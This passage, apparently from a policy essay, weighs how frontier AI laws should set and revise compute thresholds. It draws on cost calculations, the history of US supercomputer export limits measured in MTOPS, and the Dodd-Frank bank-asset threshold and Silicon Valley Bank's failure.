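Light duties therefore justify a wide scope, provided that they do some good. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the figure for property damage in SB 53, and the duty is a short safety report that costs $200,000. Covering the 40 extra models would then cost $8 million. The lower threshold pays for itself if the report reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.27 percentage points for each of the three extra dangerous models. If the duties cost $20 million a model, the reduction would have to be about 27 percentage points, which is possible only if the chance of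 catastrophe was at least that high to begin with.

The severity of the harm matters just as much. If the catastrophe were a pandemic that cost $100 billion, the $20 million duties would need to reduce its probability by only 0.27 points. People who disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe could be will therefore disagree about scope, even if they agree about every model. The calculation may also overstate the cost of the lower threshold, because one company could train several of the extra models and write a single safety framework for all of them.

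A legislature could instead keep the high threshold and add a second test for models below it. Suppose a screening test costs *s* for each of the 40 extra models and flags 8 of them, including all 3 dangerous ones. The full duties would apply only to those 8. The total cost would be 40*s* + 8*c*, compared with 40*c* for lowering the threshold, so screening is cheaper if *s* is less than 0.8*c*.

| | Cost of lowering the threshold for everyone | Cost of screening at $1 million a model |
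|---|---|---|
| Full duties cost $200,000 a model | $8 million | $41.6 million |
| Full duties cost $20 million a model | $800 million | $200 million |

Covering every model costs less than testing to find the dangerous ones when the duties are light, but more when they are heavy. Testing would be less attractive if it missed one of the three dangerous models. Somebody would also still have to decide which 40 models to test, though a lower compute threshold could select them.

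### Computer exports and a measure that wore out

American export controls on supercomputers show how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold is set at the wrong level or measures the wrong thing. The controls required licenses to sell computers above a performance limit to countries such as China, Russia and India, which might use them for military work. The government measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In January 1996, the limit for civilian buyers in those countries was 7,000 MTOPS. It rose to 28,000 for all buyers in August 2000, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000.

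Each change adjusted the limit but kept the same measure. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the measure itself was at fault. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people could link ordinary computers that needed no license into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Raising the limit to match would not have solved the problem. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS also failed to account for new processor designs and was no longer a valid way to decide which machines needed a license. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

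The controls relied on the principle that a country without access to fast machines would lack fast computing. This was roughly true at first but became less so as engineers learned to combine slow machines. Frontier AI laws could have a similar problem if developers learn to get dangerous abilities from many small models, or from one small model that runs for a long time.

The controls still had some use despite clusters. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. The Defense Department concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not provide the same capabilities as a single high-performance computer. The limit may therefore still have delayed some buyers, and it is harder to know when to abandon a failing measure if it can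 do some good for years.

The government also had weak evidence for raising the limit. By law, the president had to explain to Congress whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, what military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The president's report justifying 190,000 MTOPS predicted that such machines would be widely available in early 2002, and listed ten manufacturers. The auditors contacted all ten for a second report, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), and found that only one was making such a machine. The Commerce Department had not studied foreign supply, because industry had made its case informally. The president's report contained little on military uses.

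By then the government had revised the limit seven times since 1993, increasing it nearly a thousandfold. These revisions show the risk of letting officials set the threshold in an AI law. Companies that want a higher threshold have good reasons to lobby for it, and they have most of the information. Requiring officials to study the danger first is of little use if they can change the threshold without doing so.

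The United States replaced MTOPS in April 2006, more than five years after the auditors reported that it was invalid. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, following a December 2005 agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The new measure still counted operations per second, in weighted trillions, so the reform changed how officials calculated a computer's speed but kept speed as the criterion.

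One part of this history does not apply to AI. A government has good reason to stop controlling exports of a machine once its rivals can buy it elsewhere, because the control no longer keeps the machine from them. A duty to test AI models does not become pointless in the same way, because if 50 companies can each train a model that helps people make pathogens, there are 50 models to test.

### The $50 billion bank

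American banking law is an example of a legislature changing a threshold and adding a second route into coverage at the same time. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, on the principle that the failure of a large bank can damage the whole financial system. Critics generally accepted that the largest banks needed stricter rules, but objected that the threshold also covered regional banks that mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans.

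In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold to $250 billion. It also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion if their riskiness, complexity or other features justified it. The Federal Reserve used this power but chose relatively light rules for most of these banks.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold but far above the old one. Regulators decided that its collapse endangered the wider financial system, so they protected all its deposits, including those above the usual insurance limit. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. Nobody can be sure that the old rules would have saved the bank.

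The bank's size was only part of the danger. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble, and it had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. A lower asset threshold would have covered the bank, but it would also have covered a safer bank of the same size. The existing second route could have singled out the dangerous one, but it depended on officials recognizing the danger and being willing to act.

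### Four responses compared

A legislature that finds a flaw in the principle behind its rule can keep the rule, change the threshold, add a second way for systems to be covered, or replace the criterion.

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | Another principle supports nearly the same coverage, or the gap is small | The gap may grow without anyone noticing | Oklahoma's exemption for ready-made glasses |
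| Move the number | The measure still ranks systems well, but the threshold is too high or too low | Repeated changes can hide a failing measure | Export limits from 1993 to 2002 |
| Add a second route | The principle also applies to systems that the measure misses | Officials must find those systems and be willing to act | Federal Reserve powers over banks below $250 billion |
| Replace the criterion | No number gives an acceptable fit | The change is slow, and the new measure may be untested | The 2006 change from MTOPS |

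Keeping the rule is easiest to defend if the legislature also states the better principle. It could amend the findings or the instructions for the yearly review without changing which models the law covers today. Judges and officials would then have a sounder guide for unclear cases. This approach suits a principle that is false but has no effect on current coverage.

An agency can change a threshold quickly if it has the power to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day waiting period when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2023. A legislature can also set different thresholds for different groups. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Clean Air Act, which requires a certain permit for a chemical plant that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, but for most other facilities only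 at 250 tons. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 for large developers follows the same pattern. Adjusting thresholds works only while compute still ranks models well enough within each group.

A second route suits a principle that applies to systems the law doesn't cover, such as dangerous biology models. This route can be open-ended, like designation in the EU, or specific, like a list of named abilities. Either way, someone has to look for models that qualify. Relying on developers to identify themselves is risky, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York law on AI as a warning. Companies decided for themselves whether that law applied, which led to widespread "null compliance", meaning that when a company had published no audit, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the law or was not covered by it.

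If compute stops tracking danger, replacing the criterion is the only complete solution, but it is also the most disruptive one. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so if California changed its own, developers would have to apply two different tests until the other states followed. The State Department had a similar worry in 2002, when the United States raised its computer limit without the agreement of its Wassenaar partners. A legislature can reduce the risk by using both the old and new tests for a year or two and covering any model that meets either one. Meanwhile, regulators could compare which models each test covers before dropping the compute threshold.
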